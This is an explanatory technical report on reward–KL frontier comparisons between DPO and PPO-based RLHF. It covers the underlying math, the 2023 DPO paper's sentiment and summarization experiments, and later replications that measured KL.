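# Reward–KL frontier comparisons between DPO and PPO-based RLHF

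## What is a reward–KL frontier, and how do PPO and DPO reach a point on it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. In its classic form, developers collect human judgments about pairs of responses, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then optimize the language model against the predictions with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the second model and fits the language model directly to the judgments with a classification loss.

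PPO and DPO start from the same objective, which is to get as much reward as possible without moving far from the model that training started with. Reward alone can't show which method is better, because a method may get more reward simply by moving further from that model. A reward–KL frontier therefore plots the highest reward a method reached (vertical axis) at each distance from the starting model (horizontal axis), measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's frontier lies above PPO's, which seems odd because in theory both methods aim at the same model.

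### Preferences and rewards

Training begins from a reference model, usually a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). For any prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference model is written as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

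The human data consists of preference pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes labelers who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, so that one ranking yielded many pairs. Those labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A model of preferences thus has to deal in probabilities, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets

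$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and a response whose reward is 3 higher than another's is preferred about 95% of the time. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. The derivation of DPO depends on this invariance.

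To fit a reward model, developers minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

### The objective and its measure of distance

A policy that maximizes a learned reward with no restraint can exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference:

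$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how much the KL penalty subtracts from the reward per unit of divergence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic in a task where labelers judged the style of short continuations of stories.

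For one prompt, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and experimenters average it over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The sum runs over whole responses, hence the name sequence-level KL. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), divergence adds up along a response, and long responses leave more room for it.

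Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because it covers every string the model could write. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) discuss the usual way to estimate it in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, which is to sample responses from the policy and average the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. In one test, they trained a small model, GPT-2, with DPO to write positive film reviews, drew 4,000 responses for each of 512 prompts, and measured 6.76 nats. This means the trained model gave its own responses about 860 times the probability that the reference gave them, as a geometric mean.

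The responses have to come from the policy itself, because the formula weights each one by $\pi(y \mid x)$. Text from a preference dataset has the wrong weights. According to the documentation for one common estimator, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction if the tokens come from any other source. Multiplying each term by the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the model that produced it corrects for this. Amini and colleagues give that formula for samples from a slightly outdated copy of the policy.

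### The ideal frontier

The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and rewrite the reward as $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$. The reward and the penalty then merge into a single logarithm (the formula leaves out the arguments $x$ and $y$ for brevity):

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\Big].$$

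The denominator is the reference probability of each response times a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not sum to 1, so divide them by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, known as the partition function. The result is a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as a case of belief updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

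Each value of $\beta$ gives one such policy, with its own reward and KL. As $\beta$ falls from very large values toward zero, the policy moves from the reference toward the highest-reward responses the reference can produce, and the resulting reward–KL points form the ideal frontier. No policy can lie above this frontier, because a policy with the same KL as $\pi^*$ and a higher reward would score higher on the objective, which $\pi^*$ already maximizes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the same sweep with the coefficient inverted, so a large $\beta$ there corresponds to a small one here.

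Suppose that every response either succeeds, with reward 1, or fails, with reward 0, and that the reference succeeds half the time. The formula multiplies the probability of each successful response by $e^{1/\beta}$, keeps the probability of each failed response the same, and then normalizes. The new success rate is $p = e^{1/\beta}/(e^{1/\beta}+1)$, and the divergence is $p \ln 2p + (1-p) \ln 2(1-p)$.

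| Beta | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | almost 1.00 | 0.69 |

To succeed with certainty, the policy has to double the probability of every successful response, which requires a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Reward rises more slowly as KL increases, so the first 0.11 nats add 0.23 to the reward and the last 0.36 add only 0.12. In general, the slope of the ideal frontier at any point equals the $\beta$ that produces that point.

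A policy can diverge further from the reference than this without earning more reward. A policy that always gives one particular successful response, which the reference gives 1% of the time, also earns a reward of 1, but its KL divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. The example also shows the problem with estimating the divergence from the reference's samples instead of the policy's. At $\beta = 1$, the true divergence is 0.11, but the average log-ratio over the reference's responses is −0.12, and a KL divergence can't be negative.

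*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best policy at each KL limit is unique and has this tilted form. It also shows that a policy within the limit whose reward is a small amount $\varepsilon$ below the best lies within $\varepsilon/\beta$ nats of the optimum, in this report's notation. Two methods close to the ideal frontier at the same KL limit can therefore differ only slightly. The paper applies the limit to each prompt separately, whereas experimenters plot averages over prompts. The argument above still holds for averages, with one $\beta$ shared by all prompts.

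The ideal frontier can be estimated for a real language model if the reward function is known and the KL is small enough. Ziegler and colleagues estimated it for a model of 124 million parameters, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They sampled many continuations from the reference, reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$, and compared the result with PPO's. After 2 million training samples, PPO was still well below the ideal curve, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could not estimate the frontier at larger divergences because it would have taken too many samples. At 10 nats, the optimal policy's typical responses are roughly 22,000 times less likely under the reference, so hardly any of them appear in a sample.

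### How PPO approaches the optimum

The formula for $\pi^*$ does not make it easy to sample from $\pi^*$, since $Z(x)$ sums over all possible responses. PPO instead moves the policy toward it by trial and error. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI system that summarizes Reddit posts, and their settings give an idea of the scale. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, and training repeats four steps:

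1. Draw a batch of prompts (512 in their case) and let the current policy write a response to each.
2. Let the reward model score each complete response with a single number, which it reads off at the end-of-text token.
3. At every token, subtract $\beta$ times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference. Over the whole response these deductions add up to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, whose average is the KL penalty.
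4. Compare the outcome with the forecast of a value model, a further network that predicts the reward still to come from each token onward. Raise the probability of tokens that led to more than the forecast and lower the probability of the rest.

Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch of responses before discarding it and sampling a new one, for a million responses in all. PPO's distinctive feature is a clip in the loss used for these updates. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion since sampling (20% in their runs), the clip removes any gain from pushing it further in the same direction. The clip limits how far the policy can move on one batch, while the KL penalty applies to the policy's total distance from the reference.

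Developers can hold $\beta$ fixed or let it vary. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. For the style tasks they chose a target KL, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, and adjusted $\beta$ as training went on:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

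If the target is 6 nats and the policy has drifted to 9, the relative error of 0.5 is capped at 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. Many such steps bring the policy back to the target.

### How DPO reaches the same optimum without sampling

DPO uses the formula for $\pi^*$ in the opposite direction. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

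Any reward function is thus, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, a statement about how its optimal policy differs from the reference. The partition function is still intractable, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both. It cancels. What remains expresses the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. Rafailov and colleagues then fit the policy $\pi_\theta$ (with $\theta$ for the network's parameters) exactly as one would fit a reward model, by making the observed choices as probable as possible. Write $\Delta_w$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred response, and $\Delta_l$ for that of the other one. The loss is then

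$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big].$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. The step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs have equal weight.

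In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model implies that labelers choose a success over a failure 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy predicts that same 73%, which happens when $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios equals 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the gap has to be 2, so

$$\ln \frac{p}{0.5} - \ln \frac{1-p}{0.5} = 2,$$

and $p = 0.88$. Pairs of two successes or two failures split evenly, which keeps the proportions inside each group as they were. The policy is the one in the table, at 0.33 nats, although nobody sampled from it during training or computed a divergence.

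DPO is much lighter to run than PPO. PPO keeps three or four models in memory and generates text throughout training, whereas DPO needs the policy, the reference model and a fixed dataset of preference pairs. Researchers call PPO online because it trains on responses from the policy as it changes, and DPO offline because it trains on responses collected beforehand.

### When the two methods should agree

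PPO and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions. Both must use the same reference and the same $\beta$, and human preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function. PPO's reward model must recover that function, except for a shift that depends only on the prompt, since such a shift changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The reference must also give some probability to every response that matters, because even as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates only on responses that the reference supports (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

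DPO also needs enough pairs, and they must include the kinds of response the trained policy might produce. This property, called coverage, matters because the loss has no term for a response outside the dataset. The networks must also be flexible enough, because Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum over all possible distributions, and any given network can represent only some of them. Finally, both training runs must reach their optimum, and PPO is only an approximate optimizer, as its slow approach to the ideal curve in the sentiment task shows.

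Real training meets these conditions loosely at best. Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on the same pairs in the same order, and DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the reward models did at all three model sizes.

### Beta is a setting, and KL is a measurement

Giving PPO and DPO the same $\beta$ would not put them at the same distance from the reference. Even with perfect optimization, the distance also depends on the reward function and the reference. In the example, $\beta = 0.1$ leads to 0.69 nats when the reference succeeds half the time. If it succeeded once in a thousand tries, the same $\beta$ would lead to 6.4 nats. Multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged (*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, 2026), so a given $\beta$ has a different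 effect when developers rescale the reward alone.

Imperfect optimization further weakens the link between $\beta$ and the final divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and introduced their controller for that reason. Huang and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.05 throughout, and two of their runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached divergences of roughly 50 and 85 nats. Both runs had still increased the penalized reward, as PPO is meant to do.

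With DPO, the connection is even more indirect. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that online training applies a penalty to every fresh sample, whereas DPO moves toward the distance implied by the dataset and $\beta$ together. The DPO loss contains log-ratios on the stored responses but no measurement of the policy's own output, so a controller like the one for PPO can't adjust $\beta$ during training unless someone adds a sampling step. To find out how far a DPO policy has moved, a developer has to generate responses from it and measure the realized KL, which belongs on the horizontal axis of a frontier plot.

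### How experimenters plot a frontier

One training run traces a path through the plane of reward and KL. The path starts at the reference policy's reward and zero KL, and moves toward higher KL as training proceeds. To cover a range of KL values, experimenters train several policies per method with different values of $\beta$ or different KL targets, and save checkpoints during training. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated theirs every 100 steps. At each checkpoint, the policy answers a set of test prompts, and its average reward and average sequence-level KL give one point. A point is on a method's frontier if no other point from that method has at least as much reward at no greater KL and is strictly better on one of the two. Experimenters then compare methods by the height of their frontiers at the same KL.

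A reward–KL frontier depends partly on which reward is plotted and on the sampling temperature. In controlled experiments, researchers usually treat one function as the true reward, called the gold reward, and train the policy on a learned approximation of it, called the proxy reward. A policy that is exactly optimal for the proxy can fall well below the ideal frontier for the gold reward. Lowering the sampling temperature in effect changes the policy's distribution, and therefore its KL from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues accounted for this by building the temperature into the reference before training.

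A frontier keeps only the best points, so a method with more runs or checkpoints has more chances of a lucky one. The frontier also depends on the optimizer, not only the objective. Amini and colleagues trained 36 models on the film-review task, using an online algorithm simpler than PPO and $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Half used the standard estimate of the KL term's gradient, and half used a less noisy one. All the models had the same objective, reward and reference, but those with the less noisy estimate produced 76% of the points on the joint frontier and 95% of those below 5 nats.

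## What did the 2023 DPO paper measure?

Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL for only one task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone. For summarization, they plotted how often GPT-4 preferred each method's summaries to human-written ones at different sampling temperatures. That plot doesn't include KL, so it can't show how far either policy had moved from the reference model. It therefore doesn't support the common account that DPO was also ahead of PPO on the reward–KL frontier for summarization.

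Plotting a reward–KL frontier requires a gold reward that experimenters can compute for any response. Rafailov and colleagues could use a sentiment classifier for movie reviews, but nobody has such a function for good summaries or helpful answers, so they relied on judges for those tasks.

| Task | Starting model | PPO baseline | Measure | KL reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | GPT-2-large | Learned reward, and two versions with the gold reward | Classifier score | Yes |
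| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J | Learned reward | GPT-4 and human judges | No |
| Summaries of news articles | Policies from the Reddit task | Policy from the Reddit task | GPT-4 as judge | No |
| Single-turn dialogue | Pythia-2.8B | A public model only | GPT-4 as judge | No |

### The sentiment experiment

The prompts were the opening 2 to 8 tokens of reviews from IMDb, a movie website. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a model of 774 million parameters, on IMDb reviews to get the reference. They then built the preference data in three steps:

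1. For each of 25,000 prefixes, sample four completions from the reference.
2. Score every completion with a public sentiment classifier, which served as the gold reward.
3. Form all six possible pairs from the four completions, and label the one with the higher score as preferred.

The dataset had 150,000 pairs of responses, all generated by the reference model, which is the model DPO starts from and the one the experiment measures KL against. The pairs therefore covered outputs near the reference model about as well as an offline dataset can. For PPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained a reward model on the same pairs for three epochs and kept the checkpoint that best predicted held-out preferences.

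They also ran PPO on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward, and called this variant PPO-GT, for "ground truth". One version used the default settings of TRL, a public library for this kind of training. The other was their own, with normalized rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024 samples per step. The plot also includes two simpler baselines: fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, and "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of preferred responses, lowers that of the others, and has no reference model in its loss.

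To cover a range of KL values, the DPO paper used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO, and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO. Including the baselines, there were 22 runs. It evaluated each policy every 100 training steps.

DPO had the highest reward at every KL in the plot. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that its tradeoff "strictly dominates" PPO's, even when PPO had access to the gold reward. DPO had only four runs, and PPO had four KL targets for each variant, so the number of runs can't explain DPO's advantage.

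Other researchers have since used the experiment as a standard test. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also fine-tunes GPT-2-large on IMDb and scores responses with the same classifier, but it plots only the final checkpoint of each run, one per $\beta$. The original plot includes intermediate checkpoints as well. A policy in that plot can have a low KL either because $\beta$ was large or because training had just begun, and the frontier includes the best points of both kinds.

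### Why PPO-GT matters most

When ordinary PPO falls below DPO, its reward model may have misidentified which reviews are positive, or PPO may have maximized the reward poorly. PPO-GT rules out the first explanation because it trained on the gold reward itself.

Suppose a DPO policy and a PPO-GT policy both have a KL divergence of 6 nats, with rewards of 0.90 and 0.85 (numbers made up for illustration). Their KL penalties are equal, so the DPO policy scores 0.05 higher on PPO's own objective for any $\beta$. PPO did not reach this better policy, although the network could represent it, since both methods trained GPT-2-large from the same starting weights.

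The exact optimum of PPO's objective lies on the ideal frontier, so the result is evidence that PPO optimized imperfectly and can't be evidence that its objective is worse. If anything, the result counts against the simplest reading of the plot, which is that DPO wins because it better defines what the policy should do.

This inference requires PPO-GT to have been trained on the plotted quantity, up to scale. Normalizing the rewards doesn't affect the inference, because it is equivalent to changing $\beta$, but a nonlinear transformation would. For example, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier's log-odds as their reward. Moving from 99% to 99.9% positive raises the log-odds by 2.3, so a policy will accept a higher KL to achieve it, even though the move adds only 0.009 on a plot of probabilities.

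Rafailov and colleagues' own explanation also concerns optimization. PPO uses a value model's predictions to reduce noise in its updates. This model has to approximate a quantity that involves the intractable $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it can be hard to train. DPO needs no such model. By this account, DPO has a real advantage because its optimization problem is easier, though better PPO training could reduce that advantage.

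Independent evidence showed that PPO could struggle with tasks like this. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, for example, PPO approached the ideal curve slowly. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that a modified algorithm, NLPO, produced more fluent text with higher sentiment scores than PPO did. It also reports that loosening the KL target raised PPO's sentiment score but made the text less fluent.

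The controller that steers PPO toward a target KL can also hurt training. In an ablation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward of PPO with an adaptive controller began to fall partway through training. The policy had already drifted far from the reference, and the KL penalty grew so large that it outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but at a much higher KL. This single experiment shows that a PPO run with a KL target can end up far from the best policy at that KL, but it used different data and doesn't prove that the same thing happened on IMDb.

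In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) later investigated why PPO did badly on academic benchmarks and looked for the settings in which it performs best.

Like PPO, DPO fell short of the ideal frontier in the 2023 sentiment experiment. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that two variants of DPO earned more reward than the original at low KL.

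### Labels without magnitudes

DPO's derivation assumes that preferences are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger reward gap makes the higher-reward completion more likely to be chosen. If the classifier's probability were the reward, a labeler would choose a completion that scored 0.4 higher about 60% of the time, and one that scored 0.01 higher barely more than half the time. In the sentiment data, the higher-scoring completion was always preferred, so a pair scored 0.60 and 0.61 got the same label as a pair scored 0.20 and 0.99.

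As a result, the loss has no minimum at a finite reward gap. In the two-outcome example with $\beta = 0.5$, noisy labels led DPO to a success rate of 0.88. If labelers instead always choose a success over a failure, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, and the success rate approaches 1 for any $\beta$. The final success rate depends on when training stops. $\beta$ still matters because the loss flattens out at a smaller gap when $\beta$ is larger, but it no longer determines the policy through the formula for $\pi^*$.

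*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves more generally that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under a condition. It also proves that when the condition fails, a policy has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum if its gap between the preferred and rejected responses is wider. When discussing the plot, Rafailov and colleagues stated that "DPO and PPO optimize the same objective". That statement thus holds for the idealized problem but only loosely for this dataset.

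The other consequence is that DPO's implicit reward can't be the classifier score. At best, it puts responses in the same order. In the two-outcome example that wouldn't matter, since every success rate above one half belongs to some policy on the ideal frontier. With three outcomes, it lowers the average score at a given KL. Suppose the reference is equally likely to give responses that score 0, 0.9 and 1. Labels that record only the order would be the same if the middle score were 0.5, so an idealized DPO run, free to set each probability separately, treats the three scores as evenly spaced. It then uses some of its KL to move probability from the 0.9 response to the 1.0 response, which gains little. At 0.27 nats, this policy averages about 0.89, while the ideal policy averages about 0.92.

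*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) addresses this loss of information by requiring a wider gap on pairs where one response is much better than the other.

The missing magnitudes probably didn't matter much on the sentiment task. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same labeling rule in an earlier test, with a simulated human who always picked the continuation with the highest score. PPO with a reward model fitted to between 20,000 and 60,000 of these choices did nearly as well as PPO with direct access to the score. The missing magnitudes were a handicap for DPO but not for PPO-GT, which saw the scores themselves. DPO still came out ahead, which makes it more likely that the problem was PPO's optimization.

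### Two different controls

In this experiment, Rafailov and colleagues varied the target KL for PPO and $\beta$ for DPO, with the $\beta$ values spanning a factor of 100. The comparison is still valid because they plotted every checkpoint at the KL it actually reached.

The difference affects which parts of the KL axis each method was likely to cover. Because PPO's targets were no lower than 3 nats, its points below that level come from runs that were still moving toward a higher KL or that never reached their target. DPO had runs at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, which discourage large moves away from the reference model from the start. A PPO run with a target of 1 nat would have made the comparison fairer at low KL.

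Training steps aren't comparable between DPO and PPO either. At the paper's default batch size of 64 pairs, 100 DPO steps use 6,400 pairs. If a PPO step means one batch of 1,024 samples, 100 steps use 102,400 fresh responses, and the policy may change much more between checkpoints. The plot would then show PPO's progress at coarser intervals than DPO's. It could miss some good PPO points at low KL, though this seems unlikely to explain a gap across the whole range.

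Rafailov and colleagues did not repeat the DPO and PPO settings with different random seeds. They varied the seed only for the baseline that fine-tunes on preferred responses. Since PPO runs can vary considerably from seed to seed, one run per setting gives a rough estimate of where each method's frontier lies, with no measure of its uncertainty.

### Summaries and dialogue

For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The preference pairs came from an earlier project, in which human labelers compared summaries from a different but similar model. GPT-4 then judged each method's summaries against the human-written ones.

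At temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. PPO did best at temperature 0, and its win rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, at worst to the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning. DPO's win rate fell much less. Rafailov and colleagues noted that they had barely tuned $\beta$ for DPO, so it might have done even better with more tuning.

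DPO's four-point lead was reported without KL values, so it has several possible causes. DPO may have produced better summaries at the same distance from the reference policy, or it may have moved further from that policy. The temperature curve can't show which happened, because changing the temperature also changes the policy's divergence. A policy that keeps its quality at high temperature may just be more sharply peaked, so the extra randomness affects its outputs less.

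The human evaluation compared summaries from DPO at temperature 0.25 with summaries from PPO at temperature 0. Volunteers, mostly Stanford students, preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time, in 272 judgments of about 150 pairs. Sampling error alone is about 6 to 8 percentage points either way, so this is only modest evidence that DPO had a small lead. GPT-4's judgments of the same comparison depended on the prompt. It preferred DPO 54% of the time when the prompt included concision as a criterion, and 47% when it didn't. Rafailov and colleagues used the concision prompt for their main results because it produced judgments closer to the human ones, and because without it GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

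Two other comparisons from the same evaluation put the 58% in context. The SFT model, which had no preference training, won 43% of its comparisons with PPO. This suggests that these judges found PPO's summaries only slightly better than the SFT model's, and a stronger PPO policy would have been harder to beat. PPO at temperature 1 won only 17% of its comparisons with PPO at temperature 0, so changing the temperature of one policy made a much bigger difference than changing the training method.

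Rafailov and colleagues tested the summarizers on unfamiliar material, news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time at temperature 0, against 26% for PPO. At temperature 0.25 the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO's lead was larger than on Reddit posts, even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit prompts that DPO never used. Both policies lost to the reference summaries more often than they won, and the comparison involves only one trained policy per method.

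The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested a public PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base version of Pythia-2.8B. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO performed about as well as this procedure, which requires far too much computation for everyday use.

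### What the authors claimed

The paper's main claims were practical. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as stable, needing little compute and little hyperparameter tuning. They said it controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or improved on existing methods for summaries and dialogue. They did not claim that PPO could never do better.

*Direct Preference Optimization* also treats PPO fairly. It plots both the default PPO from the TRL library and a version tuned to perform better, and it applies the same changes to PPO with a learned reward. A developer choosing a method has reason to care about what PPO achieves after a reasonable amount of work, and the sentiment frontier is a reasonable measure of that for one small model and one easy reward.

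Later work supports the claim that DPO takes fewer resources than PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compares the two methods across many datasets, describes DPO as more efficient in compute, speed and engineering effort. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* quotes the developers of Starling, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, who found DPO simpler to implement and PPO's hyperparameters hard to optimize. Once they had good settings, though, the online methods gave "comparably strong results".

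## Did later experiments reproduce DPO's lead over PPO?

Later experiments on summarization mostly did not reproduce DPO's lead. When researchers measured the KL of both policies, PPO's reward was usually about as high as DPO's or higher, and PPO often stayed much closer to the reference model. There is less evidence on sentiment, the one task where Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL, because later work on that task has focused more on improving DPO than on testing PPO.

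### The sentiment task again

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, ran both methods on the sentiment task as baselines for their new method, EXO. As in 2023, the policies started from GPT-2-large and completed the openings of IMDb reviews. The gold reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the review was positive. At each checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated the sequence-level KL from 2,048 samples, four completions for each of 512 test openings.

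They trained one version of DPO on preference pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues had. For a second version, they sampled four or eight completions per opening from the reference policy, scored them with a reward model fitted to the pairs, and trained the policy to match target probabilities computed from the scores. The second version learns how much better one completion is than another.

EXO reached higher reward than the baselines at the same KL, both with preference pairs and with a reward model. DPO did better with the scores of four completions than with pairs, but its frontier got worse with eight. Ji and colleagues did not say whether PPO's frontier was above or below that of either version of DPO, so their stated findings don't show which method did better.

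Their experiment also has no counterpart to PPO-GT, the 2023 runs with the gold reward, so it can't separate errors in the reward model from poor optimization. Each method used only one KL coefficient on this task, so their frontiers show how reward and KL changed during training, whereas Rafailov and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and the KL target.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* reruns DPO on the same task but has no PPO runs. It compares the original loss with the offset version at three dataset sizes, using 14 values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 5. The offset version supplied every point on the joint frontier at 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of the points at 7,500.

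In the reruns, DPO's position on the KL axis also depended heavily on the number of preference pairs. Over the same range of $\beta$, the policies' KL was about ten times as large with 10,000 pairs as with 7,500. Rafailov and colleagues had used 150,000. With 5,000 pairs, the offset version of DPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of only 0.4 nats, far below the lowest KL target for PPO in 2023.

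### Summaries with the KL measured

The 2023 paper reported win rates for summarization but not KL. Two later papers report both for the same dataset, TL;DR. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces DR-PO, a variant of PPO that starts its training responses partway through human-written summaries. *REBEL* (2024) introduces an algorithm of the same name, which updates the policy by regression so that differences in log-probability match differences in reward.

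The two papers have similar setups. Both trained Pythia models with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network. They limited summaries to 53 tokens, averaged results over three random seeds, and had GPT-4 compare 600 summaries with human-written ones. In both, DPO trained on the preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model fitted to those pairs and sampled its own summaries for a separate set of posts.

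| Experiment | DPO reward | PPO reward | DPO KL (nats) | PPO KL (nats) | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REBEL*, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.10 | 1.74 | 29.6 | 29.3 | 42.7% | 51.7% |
| *REBEL*, 2.8 billion parameters | 2.40 | 2.37 | 64.3 | 27.2 | 53.7% | 67.4% |
| Chang and colleagues, 2.8 billion parameters | not reported | 1.17 | 37.3 | 16.3 | 52.6% | 62.3% |

The result is clearest for the smaller model. The PPO policy's reward was 1.64 higher than the DPO policy's, and its KL divergence from the reference was slightly lower, so the PPO policy dominates.

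At 2.8 billion parameters, *REBEL* reports a reward for DPO that is only 0.03 higher than PPO's, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. DPO's KL is 37 nats higher, which makes it more than twice PPO's. Neither policy dominates, because DPO has both the higher reward and the higher KL. But DPO would have the higher KL-penalized reward only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0008, and Huang and colleagues, whose implementation the paper followed for both methods, had set $\beta$ to 0.05.

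A gap of 37 nats is large for such short texts. If a summary uses all 53 tokens, 64.3 nats is about 1.2 nats per token, so the DPO policy gives the tokens it writes a geometric mean of about 3.4 times the probability that the reference does. For PPO, the factor is about 1.7.

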